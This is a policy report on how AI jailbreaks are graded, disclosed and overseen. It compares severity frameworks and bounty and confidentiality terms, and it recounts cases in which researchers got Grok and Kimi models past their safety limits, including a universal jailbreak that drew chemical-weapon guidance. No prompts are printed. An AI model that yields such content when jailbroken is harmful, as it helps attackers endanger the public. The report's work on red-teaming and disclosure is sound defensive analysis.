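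CVSS measures the severity of the flaw itself, while the CJS rating measures only what the jailbreak adds. Log4Shell still has a CVSS base score of 10 out of 10 because of what it lets an attacker do to an unpatched server. A security team could therefore be right to treat the flaw as critical and the jailbreak used to find it as trivial.

A low rating doesn't mean the safeguard worked. Suppose the bakery's assistant gives away the lemon cake recipe a week after a former pastry chef published it in a cookbook. The leak does the bakery almost no harm, but the assistant failed just as it would have if the recipe had still been secret, and the same trick may also get the chocolate cake recipe. A developer can use a CJS-0 rating to decide what to fix first, but should still count the jailbreak when reporting how well its safeguards held.

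### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *Explained*, Kumari lists four factors that closely resemble Anthropic's: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The Forum is inviting comments until 21 December and plans to test the framework on a range of jailbreaks.

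Ferreira (2026) explains in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that each factor gets a rating from 0 to 3 and that the Forum groups the ratings as severity and likelihood. Gain and scope fit naturally under severity, and the two kinds of ease under likelihood. The Forum measures gain against a baseline that changes as other tools improve.

Scoring severity and likelihood separately preserves information that a single total would lose. Suppose one jailbreak scores 3 for gain, 3 for scope and 0 for both kinds of ease, while another scores 1, 1, 2 and 2, so both total 6. The first is very dangerous, but only a few specialists can find or use it, so the developer's most urgent task is to keep it from leaking while engineers work on a fix. The second gives a little help to many people, and secrecy would do much less to contain it.

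Both Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework cover only cyber jailbreaks. In cybersecurity, a tester can often check an answer by running the code on an isolated machine, and can quickly try the same task on a weaker model. Nobody can safely test instructions for a biological weapon that way, so a scale for biology would have to rely much more on expert opinion about whether an answer works and what it adds to the information in textbooks.

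### Two schemes built for other purposes

CNAS designed its scheme for officials who have to respond to a jailbreak. The scheme rates universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion, without points or a formula. Unlocks covers how dangerous the content is and whether attackers could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, and distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing the exact prompt.

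The most useful addition is depth, which records whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic and the Forum have no separate axis for this. A depth rating would show how AISI's attack on Fable 5 progressed from single questions to some multi-step attacks.

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, compares techniques across the industry. In *Quantifying the Unruly*, 0DIN presents its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) as a way to rank jailbreaks by priority, as CVSS does for software flaws. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula for the score, which runs from 0 to 10:

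score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × R + 0.30 × F).

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique breaks, and M is the share of tested models it breaks. R is the share of harmful subjects to which attackers can adapt the technique, and F is fidelity, the amount of prohibited content in the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 when it works on three of five vendors and seven of ten models, attackers can adapt it to two of three subjects, and its average fidelity is 80%.

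Separate modules produce the fidelity scores for subjects such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats and copyright violations (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). The formula doesn't account for what attackers could already find elsewhere. A technique that reliably extracts a famous song's lyrics from every model could outscore one that gets new cyberweapons from a single model.

Kumari also describes Microsoft's approach, which is to judge a jailbreak by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access or triggered automated actions. This suits a company investigating an incident on its own network, because the same jailbreak may be harmless in a chatbot but disastrous in an agent that can delete customer records. It is less suitable for a developer deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak that no one has misused yet.

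### Rating the Amazon finding

The last column of the table applies the schemes to the Amazon finding as Anthropic describes it.

| Subject of the rating | Anthropic | Forum | CNAS | 0DIN | Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks | None | None; weaker models could do the same |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality | Adaptability to other subjects | Narrow; several flaws in one codebase |
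| Ease of use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Part of diffusion | None | High; apparently a plain request |
| Ease of obtaining it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion | None | High, once Anthropic had described it |
| Length of task | None | None | Depth | None | Unclear |
| Products affected | None | None | None | Vendors and models | Fable 5 |

The result is CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale because its capability gain is zero, even though it might have earned points on the other three axes. In the Forum's framework, its severity would be at or near the bottom and its likelihood near the top. An official using CNAS's scheme would classify it as a narrow jailbreak that unlocks capabilities people already have.

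CNAS wants the government's response to match the rating. The options it lists range from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. If Anthropic's description is accurate, a patch would have been enough, but the June order went straight to the most drastic option.

0DIN's formula gives a middling score. Suppose the technique breaks one of five vendors and one of ten models, can't be adapted to other subjects and has perfect fidelity. The score is then

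10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0 + 0.30 × 1) = 3.65.

If the same technique worked on every vendor's models, the score would rise to 7. The rating on Anthropic's scale could fall, because attackers have little reason to jailbreak Fable 5 for an answer they can get from every other model. The two schemes measure different things, since a technique that works everywhere is a serious problem for the industry even if using it on any one product makes little difference to an attacker.

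The schemes that account for existing tools therefore all rate the finding as minor, but only because Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. If the weaker models had failed, capability gain would have been above zero, and the points for an easy and widely known technique would have counted in full. The same prompt and answer could then have been rated high instead of informational.

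### What belongs in the baseline

Anthropic names the models it compared with Fable 5 but doesn't say how many tries each had or whether the testers told them where to look. Both details affect the result. Suppose a weaker model finds a certain vulnerability in 2% of tries and the jailbroken Fable 5 finds it in 50%. An attacker would need an average of 50 tries with the weaker model and two with Fable 5. A tester who gives the weaker model ten tries has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while one who gives it 100 tries has an 87% chance. The first tester would probably report a capability gain, and the second would probably report none.

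A fair comparison would count false alarms against the weaker models as well, by applying Anthropic's rule about unreliable output to them, because a model that gives the right answer among fifty wrong ones has hardly matched one that gives it straight away.

A demonstration may also not show everything a jailbreak can do. If Amazon's technique would have worked on much harder code too, showing that other models can match its simple examples proves little. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. To check that independently, a tester would have to try the jailbreak on problems the weaker models can't solve.

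It is also unclear whether the baseline should include models that give the answer only after being jailbroken. Anthropic measures gain against "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could be read either way. FAR.AI, for example, jailbroke Grok 4.5 cheaply. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an available resource, then a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gives the same help provides no capability gain, and one company's weak safeguards lower the ratings of jailbreaks of other companies' models. This problem may not arise for Fable 5, because Anthropic reported on 12 June that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass.

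A rating based on the baseline can make sense for each product but mislead about the whole industry. Suppose three companies sell models that attackers can jailbreak to write the same malware. Each company can truthfully claim that its own jailbreak adds nothing, because attackers could use the other two models, so none has an urgent reason to fix the flaw. A government deciding whether to withdraw one product should look at the gain over existing tools, since criminals would switch to another model. If it is writing rules for all three companies, it should consider what attackers could do if none of the models had the flaw.

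The baseline can also fall. If the other two companies fix their models, the third company's unfixed jailbreak becomes the only way to get the malware, and its rating should go up. A model whose weights are public can't be withdrawn, so anything it can do stays in the baseline. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used in the comparison, and it needs to be reassessed when that list changes.

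### Who should grade

The developer knows its product best and has the logs, but it gains from a low rating. Anthropic helped to write a scale on which its own most damaging incident would probably rate zero. That doesn't make the scale wrong, since the Log4Shell example is sound and the partners working on the draft include Amazon, whose researchers made the finding. But the rule that nobody can lower the calculated level protects against bias only after someone has scored the axes. Before then, a developer can get a low rating by choosing a generous baseline and scoring capability gain at zero.

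Finders have the opposite incentive when a bounty pays more for serious jailbreaks. Under 0DIN's formula, for example, a finder can raise a technique's score by making it work on more vendors' models. That work is useful, but the formula then rewards techniques for working on many models rather than for being dangerous. Rivals may also benefit from a high rating. Amazon's interests were mixed, because a suspension of Fable 5 hurts a competitor to its own models but also takes a product away from its cloud customers.

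CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry and rate the risk. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Government testing would deal with the baseline problem better than a developer's own comparison, because the same testers would examine every company's models.

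Government graders have interests of their own, though. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it might find a powerful jailbreak useful. Secrecy is another concern. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating the cyber risks of frontier models but does not plan to publish the details. Its columnist thinks there is little to hide yet, because the methods for judging models are still immature. If so, a government rating might not be much more reliable than a company's, and outsiders would find it harder to spot mistakes.

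One solution is to divide the work. The finder could show how much effort the attack takes, and the developer could supply the logs. An outside laboratory could compare the jailbroken model with other tools, using a list of baseline tools and a number of tries that it had set before seeing the finding. The public record could give the score on each axis, the tools in the baseline and any disagreement between graders without revealing the prompt. For software flaws, the US National Vulnerability Database has often published its own CVSS score alongside the software maker's, so readers could see where the two differed.

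An organiser could also measure bias among graders. They could remove the company and model names from twenty old jailbreaks and ask developers, finders and government experts to rate them independently. The same people could later rate the cases with the names restored. If Anthropic's staff then rated Claude jailbreaks a level lower, that would be a large bias, because each level on Anthropic's scale is several times more serious than the one below it.

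## How attacks are reported, fixed and made public

Nobody can rate or fix a jailbreak until its finder tells someone. If she posts the working prompt online, criminals can use it before the developer responds, but if she tells only the developer, the company may do nothing and the public may never learn of the weakness. Software companies and security researchers disagreed about the same problem for years before settling on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. AI developers have adopted only parts of it for jailbreaks.

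### How software flaws become public

Suppose a researcher discovers that a bakery's online shop lets any customer read other customers' addresses. The bakery bought the shop's software from a company that also sells it to thirty other shops. On 1 March, the researcher reports the flaw privately to the company and agrees to a 90-day embargo, during which she will keep the flaw confidential. The company writes a fix in April, and the shops install it. On 30 May, the company and the researcher publish an advisory that describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and credits her with the discovery.

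The embargo on publishing a flaw gives the company time to protect its customers. The deadline matters just as much, because the company knows the flaw will become public even if the fix isn't ready. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives 90 days as the usual period.

If a company doesn't reply, or a flaw affects many companies' products, the researcher can turn to a go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of security flaws since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a note about the flaw and give it a CVE identifier, a shared public reference number.

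In August 2026, AI Frontiers published a proposal to do the same for jailbreaks. Its authors are Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR.AI. They stress that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely once CERT/CC is handling it.

### What changes for a jailbreak

In one way, jailbreaks should be easier to deal with than software flaws. Customers have to install a software fix themselves, and some will forget, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers can update the safeguards for every customer at once. Such a developer could therefore manage with a shorter embargo on publishing the attack.

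It is hard to tell when a jailbreak is fixed. A programmer can correct a line of code that leaks data and check that the leak has stopped, but a developer that trains a classifier on a reported jailbreak may block the original prompt and miss a reworded one. An advisory published after a partial fix could lead attackers to a variant that still works. One solution is to publish the jailbreak's existence, effect and general class at the disclosure deadline, and the exact prompt much later or never.

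No fix can reach downloaded copies of a model with public weights, so a longer embargo would protect only the developer's own service.

A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Unlike AI, software has an established way to handle shared flaws. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that someone reporting a flaw responsibly to a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. If they tell only one, the others may never hear of it. In their survey of reporting forms, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

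Many companies don't treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 96 had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 48 explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Policies covered jailbreaks only 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. Companies seem more willing to accept reports of attacks on their own property and their customers' data than reports of answers that might harm somebody else. Yet most of the public incidents in the study concerned unsafe content.

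### Where a finder can take a jailbreak

The options at the leading developers vary by company and sometimes by the subject of the jailbreak. The table shows the options that Barton-Cooper and Gleave described in August 2026, with details from Anthropic's terms.

| Developer | Route for jailbreaks | Open to | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Bounty of up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
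| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid programme | Anyone | No agreement to sign; finder coordinates timing with Anthropic and may tell other affected developers |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty | Accepted applicants | Agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | Any user | None stated |
| SpaceXAI | Email address for safety reports | Anyone | None stated |
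| Meta | Excluded from its vulnerability programme | Nobody | Does not apply |

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without express permission, they may not disclose any jailbreak they find, the test questions, details of the classifiers or the names of other participants. The published terms, dated March 2026, give no end date for these restrictions. Anthropic may share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them.

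Anthropic treats ordinary security flaws differently. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it supports researchers' right to publish and asks them only to coordinate the timing. They must still wait for written notice before they tell anyone, so a slow reply could delay them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers when the company reveals flaws it finds in other people's software.

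Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is close to that model. It launched on the bug bounty site HackerOne soon after the export controls ended, and was still inviting submissions in late November 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes, because the dispute over Fable 5 gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled cyber reports well. That is plausible, but biology also calls for more caution. A leaked set of questions about biological weapons could guide an attacker, and protecting a population against a new disease takes longer than patching a server. These are good reasons to keep prompts, answers and test questions secret, but not to hide the fact that somebody found a jailbreak and Anthropic fixed it.

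Finders must also choose between being paid and publishing, because each of the two programmes allows only one. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google's vulnerability programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack Google defines, according to Longpre and colleagues. Reports about harmful content go elsewhere. Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

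Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both claims can be true, since a developer may stop one class quickly and still need years to make its models robust. But Google's reason is mainly a reason not to promise a quick fix. If a fix will take a long time, the company has more reason to hear about the problem early, and in the meantime it could watch for accounts that use the technique.

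The two authors also tried Google's alternatives. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and can't track the report. A separate form covers content that breaks the law in the user's country, and it warns that submitting a report doesn't guarantee any action. Neither option has a place to describe the technique, so a finder could report many harmful answers without telling Google that one prompt had produced them all.

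### Two reports that went unanswered

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. He attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

Newer Grok models are much more resistant to his technique. The company may have acted on his report without telling him, or improved its safeguards for other reasons. Someone who reports an attack and hears nothing back can't tell which happened, so they can't judge when it is safe to publish.

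The second case involves Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, and Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică* relays the BBC's account. Mindgard said that in July 2026 it got two versions, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to ignore their safety limits. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later. On 12 September, 47 days after the first email, it published a blog post that left out essential details of the method. Mindgard said Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment.

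Moonshot told the BBC that it valued outside contributions and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. In an email asking Mindgard for more information, it wrote that its model generally had a high refusal rate for such requests in internal tests. A high refusal rate doesn't address the findings, because a jailbreak is meant to get past refusals.

Mindgard did not show that Kimi's answers would work in practice, though a headline such as *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) can give that impression. Mindgard sells security testing and gains from publicity. It also went public after about half the usual 90 days. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, defended the decision by saying that Mindgard had warned Moonshot first and withheld the key details. Moonshot had not replied and there was no agreed embargo, so Mindgard had to choose the date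 itself. A go-between could have pressed Moonshot for an answer and set a deadline that both sides knew.

Developers may have a legal reason not to answer jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could later help someone sue a developer for negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew some of its support. This shows that liability worries developers, but not that any of them ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Silence would also be a poor defence, since the person who reported the jailbreak could produce the email in court.

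### Narrower agreements and public grading rules

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now, including changes to their confidentiality agreements. The agreements would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. Researchers could also alert governments and any other developer whose models the jailbreak affects.

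Developers would publish the rules they use to grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the decision in published statistics. The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework is a step towards such rules for cyber jailbreaks.

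Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Developers would also regularly share jailbreaks and defences with each other. The Forum has already brokered an agreement to do this among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want those members to disclose how much they use it.

Both authors look for jailbreaks, so they would gain from greater freedom to publish, but they are also well placed to see who chooses not to take part. They quote one potential participant in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, who was interested in the subject but thought a confidentiality agreement was "a lot to ask". A few comments on an internet forum can't show how many skilled people feel the same way. A developer could find out by offering half of its invited experts the current agreement and the other half one that expires after 90 days, then comparing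 acceptance rates.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. Even a general description of an attack can help attackers if the fix is partial, and a participant who knows the test questions or the classifier design could use them to cause harm for years. Publishing in two stages would protect these details, and developers would mainly lose the ability to hide embarrassing results.

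Developers may find the exception for governments harder to accept, because they might fear that any bounty participant could set off a suspension like Fable 5's in June. But Amazon's report reached officials without such an exception, and officials would probably respond more proportionately to a report that included a severity rating and described the planned fix.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

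For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports year-round from users and researchers whose identities it had checked. Its staff would grade each jailbreak by common rules, with help from outside specialists. The staff would then alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share ways of blocking the attack.

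After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help finders publish their findings and would pay them from a fund supplied by the developers. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. Readers could then see which companies took months to respond and which took days.

A group of university researchers had an earlier version of this idea, called a Disclosure Coordination Center. Myers's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes talks about piloting it. Recent federal initiatives also call for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to Carnegie Mellon.

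The most serious objection is the risk of a leak. A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many of the leading models in one place, and a thief would need to break in only once. Telling more developers adds to the risk. Suppose ten of them receive a jailbreak and each has a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

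With only one recipient, it would be 2%. But the other nine developers would remain vulnerable without knowing it, and criminals might find the same technique themselves. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by testing each jailbreak itself and sending the prompt only to developers whose models fail. It could delete the working prompt after those developers had confirmed their fixes, though it would then need another way to check whether the flaw had returned.

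Funding is another difficulty, because a body that depends on developers' money may hesitate to publish figures that embarrass them. The funders could commit money several years in advance and have no say in how staff grade reports. Participation would also be voluntary unless governments required it, and the developers that ignore emails today have the least reason to join.

### FLARE-AI and the companies that helped design it

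Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form called FLARE-AI. Someone reporting a problem fills in one form, and the software uses her answers to suggest developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive it. She can remove any of them, or download the report and send it herself. The site also lists 15 existing reporting systems and explains when to use each.

By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on its own servers. This avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge would attract attackers. It also means FLARE-AI can't grade jailbreaks, enforce embargoes or follow up with developers who don't reply. It relies for these tasks on organisations such as CERT/CC, whose reporting platform now connects to it.

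Developers helped with the tool's design, but there is little public evidence that they use it. The team consulted experts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, and the paper reports that several organisations have committed to connecting their systems. But when the tool launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few unnamed organisations that had agreed to receive them. The team plans to reach recipients partly through official email addresses, so a report to an unresponsive company could end up in the same kind of inbox as Barton-Cooper's did.

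The simplest test of FLARE-AI would be to compare reports sent through it with reports sent directly to developers, measuring how many reports developers acknowledge, how many lead to a fix and how long developers take.

### Protection for the finder

A finder may also break the developer's rules just by looking for a jailbreak. Terms of service usually forbid attempts to get past safeguards and allow the company to close an account or sue. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. One artist showed that Midjourney's image generator closely copied existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, and replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

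The researchers proposed that companies make two promises. The first, a *legal safe harbour*, is a commitment not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. The company would waive the parts of its terms that forbid the research, and would not bring claims under two US laws, one against unauthorised access to computers and one against breaking copy protection. If a third party sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work had been done in good faith.

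A *technical safe harbour* protects the researcher's access. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, let researchers appeal suspensions, and restore their accounts if the research proved genuine. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for the agreed period, and stop testing if they came across other people's private data.

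Criminals would gain little under the legal promise by claiming to be researchers, because a court or other reviewer would look at what they had done. Someone who used a jailbreak to attack a hospital would have no protection. A company's promise also could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which is a matter for governments.

The objection is stronger against the technical promise, since a monitoring system can't wait for a court. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for their use of the model. The alternative is a fair appeal after a suspension. For biological weapons, prior approval seems safer. An honest researcher may lose a week waiting for approval, but an attacker who keeps access for that week could get the rest of the instructions. For less dangerous subjects, an appeal would probably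 be enough, and it would be open to people without a university's backing.

A neutral party should also decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this themselves, so a researcher who embarrassed either company had to trust that company to be fair.

OpenAI made the clearest concession. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. How far Anthropic has moved is less clear. In May 2026, the HackerOne record for Anthropic's older disclosure programme listed HackerOne's standard safe harbour, but the field for HackerOne's AI safe harbour was empty. The Fable 5 programme does invite anyone to submit cyber jailbreaks, and participants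 accepted into a bounty programme may attack the systems it covers.

HackerOne has also called for stronger legal protection for independent AI researchers (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*). Its support carries some weight because its customers include developers such as Anthropic. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that safe harbours might not clearly cover jailbreaks, because so many security programmes exclude jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a way to get chemical weapon instructions from a model may therefore have to admit to breaking the company's rules to report it.

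## Who decides whether the evidence is enough

Someone has to decide, using test records, severity ratings and jailbreak reports, whether a model can go on sale or stay on sale. That person usually works for the developer. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing also still takes place inside the companies.

Whoever decides needs a rule for turning test results into a yes or a no. Clymer and colleagues, some of them AISI researchers, give one in their example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their hypothetical developer has to show that an assistant with its safeguards on adds no more expected harm per year than a threshold, T, which the developer sets in advance.

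### From red-teamers' hours to expected harm

Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone misusing the model would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered in whatever order they like, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as a model without safeguards would give). The developer records how many requests each red-teamer got answered and how long it took, then adds time for account bans. It combines the results to estimate E(r), the time someone must spend evading the safeguards to get r requests answered.

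That time alone doesn't show how many people would cause harm. Experts therefore estimate how many serious attempts people make each year, how much harm each success does, and how long people keep trying. They also estimate how likely people are to succeed after a given time, both without an assistant and with an unguarded one. An attempt counts as serious if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.

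In this model, safeguards work by delaying people. A novice who asks an unguarded assistant Q useful questions a day has asked r of them after r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice gets to the same point E(r) days later, so

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q),

where p is the chance of success. In the paper's example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. Sixty answers therefore take 20 days with an unguarded assistant. If red-teamers needed 40 days to get sixty answers past the safeguards, a novice would need 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and many would give up first.

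The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the harm per success, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. The developer calculates R for the guarded assistant, subtracts what R would be with no assistant at all, and compares the difference with T. (The paper's printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the unguarded curve, apparently by mistake.)

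Clymer and colleagues leave most of the inputs as symbols, so the bakery example uses some invented values. Suppose 100 rivals a year try to copy the bakery's cakes, each success costs it $50,000, and it will accept at most $100,000 a year in losses caused by the assistant. Rivals can use three answers a day. Testers found that getting a day's worth of answers past the safeguards takes two extra days, so rivals need 60 days to achieve what they could in 20 with an unguarded assistant.

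| How long a rival keeps trying | Share of rivals | Success with no assistant | Success with an unguarded assistant | Success with the guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30% | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| 120 days | 20% | 5% | 40% | 9% |
| Expected successes per year | | 1.3 | 16.5 | 2.4 |

The guarded assistant adds 1.1 successes a year, or $55,000 in losses, so the bakery can launch it. Without safeguards, it would add 15.2 successes and $760,000.

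### The assumption that matters most

The result depends most on the assumption that real misusers need at least as long as the red-teamers to get past the safeguards. Suppose the bakery's rivals need only half as long, one extra day for each day's worth of answers. Their chances of success after 30, 60 and 120 days might then be 1%, 5% and 20%. The expected number of successes rises to 6.0, and the added losses more than quadruple to $235,000, over twice what the bakery will accept.

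Clymer and colleagues try to make sure the assumption holds. The developer in their paper hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than the others and gives none of them shares in the company. The contractors have at least as much information and as many resources as a novice would, and they can start with the easiest requests.

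These measures are convincing for a novice who works alone, but less so for one who copies an expert's jailbreak. Once a working prompt is public, evasion time falls close to zero for everybody, and the bakery's figure approaches 16.5. The paper proposes that red-teamers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and that the developer buy any that a novice might afford. That would catch jailbreaks for sale but do little about those shared among friends.

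The model makes six simplifying assumptions. According to the paper, some are false, but a developer can make all of them conservative. One of the more doubtful is that people make the same number of attempts whether or not the assistant exists. If the bakery's assistant prompts another 100 rivals to try, the guarded version leads to 4.8 successes a year. The assistant then adds 3.5 successes a year, or $175,000 in losses, and fails the test even though its safeguards are no weaker.

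Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they warn that too many cautious guesses would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The $100,000 threshold is less precise than it looks, because the bakery's answer changed twice when one guess changed. The model is still better than an unexplained judgement that the safeguards are adequate, because critics can see which guess to dispute.

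### Reopening the decision after release

The developer in the example keeps testing after launch, perhaps through a permanent bounty, and updates its estimate as new jailbreaks appear. If the estimate shows that risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

A simulation tested whether a one-month response time is short enough if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In the simulation, people already partway through an attempt start to progress as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant. With the example inputs, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that needs one month to respond would have about two months to notice the jailbreak.

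The one-month figure is an arbitrary choice, and the three-month figure depends on the inputs. The scheme works only when causing the harm takes weeks or months, as it might with a biological weapon. If a universal jailbreak let someone do large-scale damage in a few days, a month would be much too long, and the paper leaves that problem open. This gap is serious for cybersecurity, which was the subject of the jailbreaks that caused the most trouble for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

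AISI presents the safety case as one possible approach and expects some developers to need stricter thresholds. In its example, the developer sets the threshold, hires the red-teamers, chooses the experts and decides what to do about the result. Someone who doesn't trust the developer will want an outsider to do at least one of these jobs.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Soon after Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter argues that developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. It also calls for several evaluator organisations with different expertise, and for evaluators to keep full editorial control.

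Anthropic acted first, announcing employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

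Publication had been a sticking point. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, to protect their trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories that it and METR agreed on in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

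METR has already criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This shows that an evaluator can criticise a company and still be invited back, although one example doesn't show that this will always happen.

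METR has also reviewed redactions before. For a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed, among other things, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for each kind of redaction. Readers still couldn't see the missing passages, but they didn't have to rely on Anthropic alone to judge whether the redactions were reasonable.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is generous to Anthropic because, unlike a bank, it chose its examiner. That examiner, METR, can only publish, while bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices.

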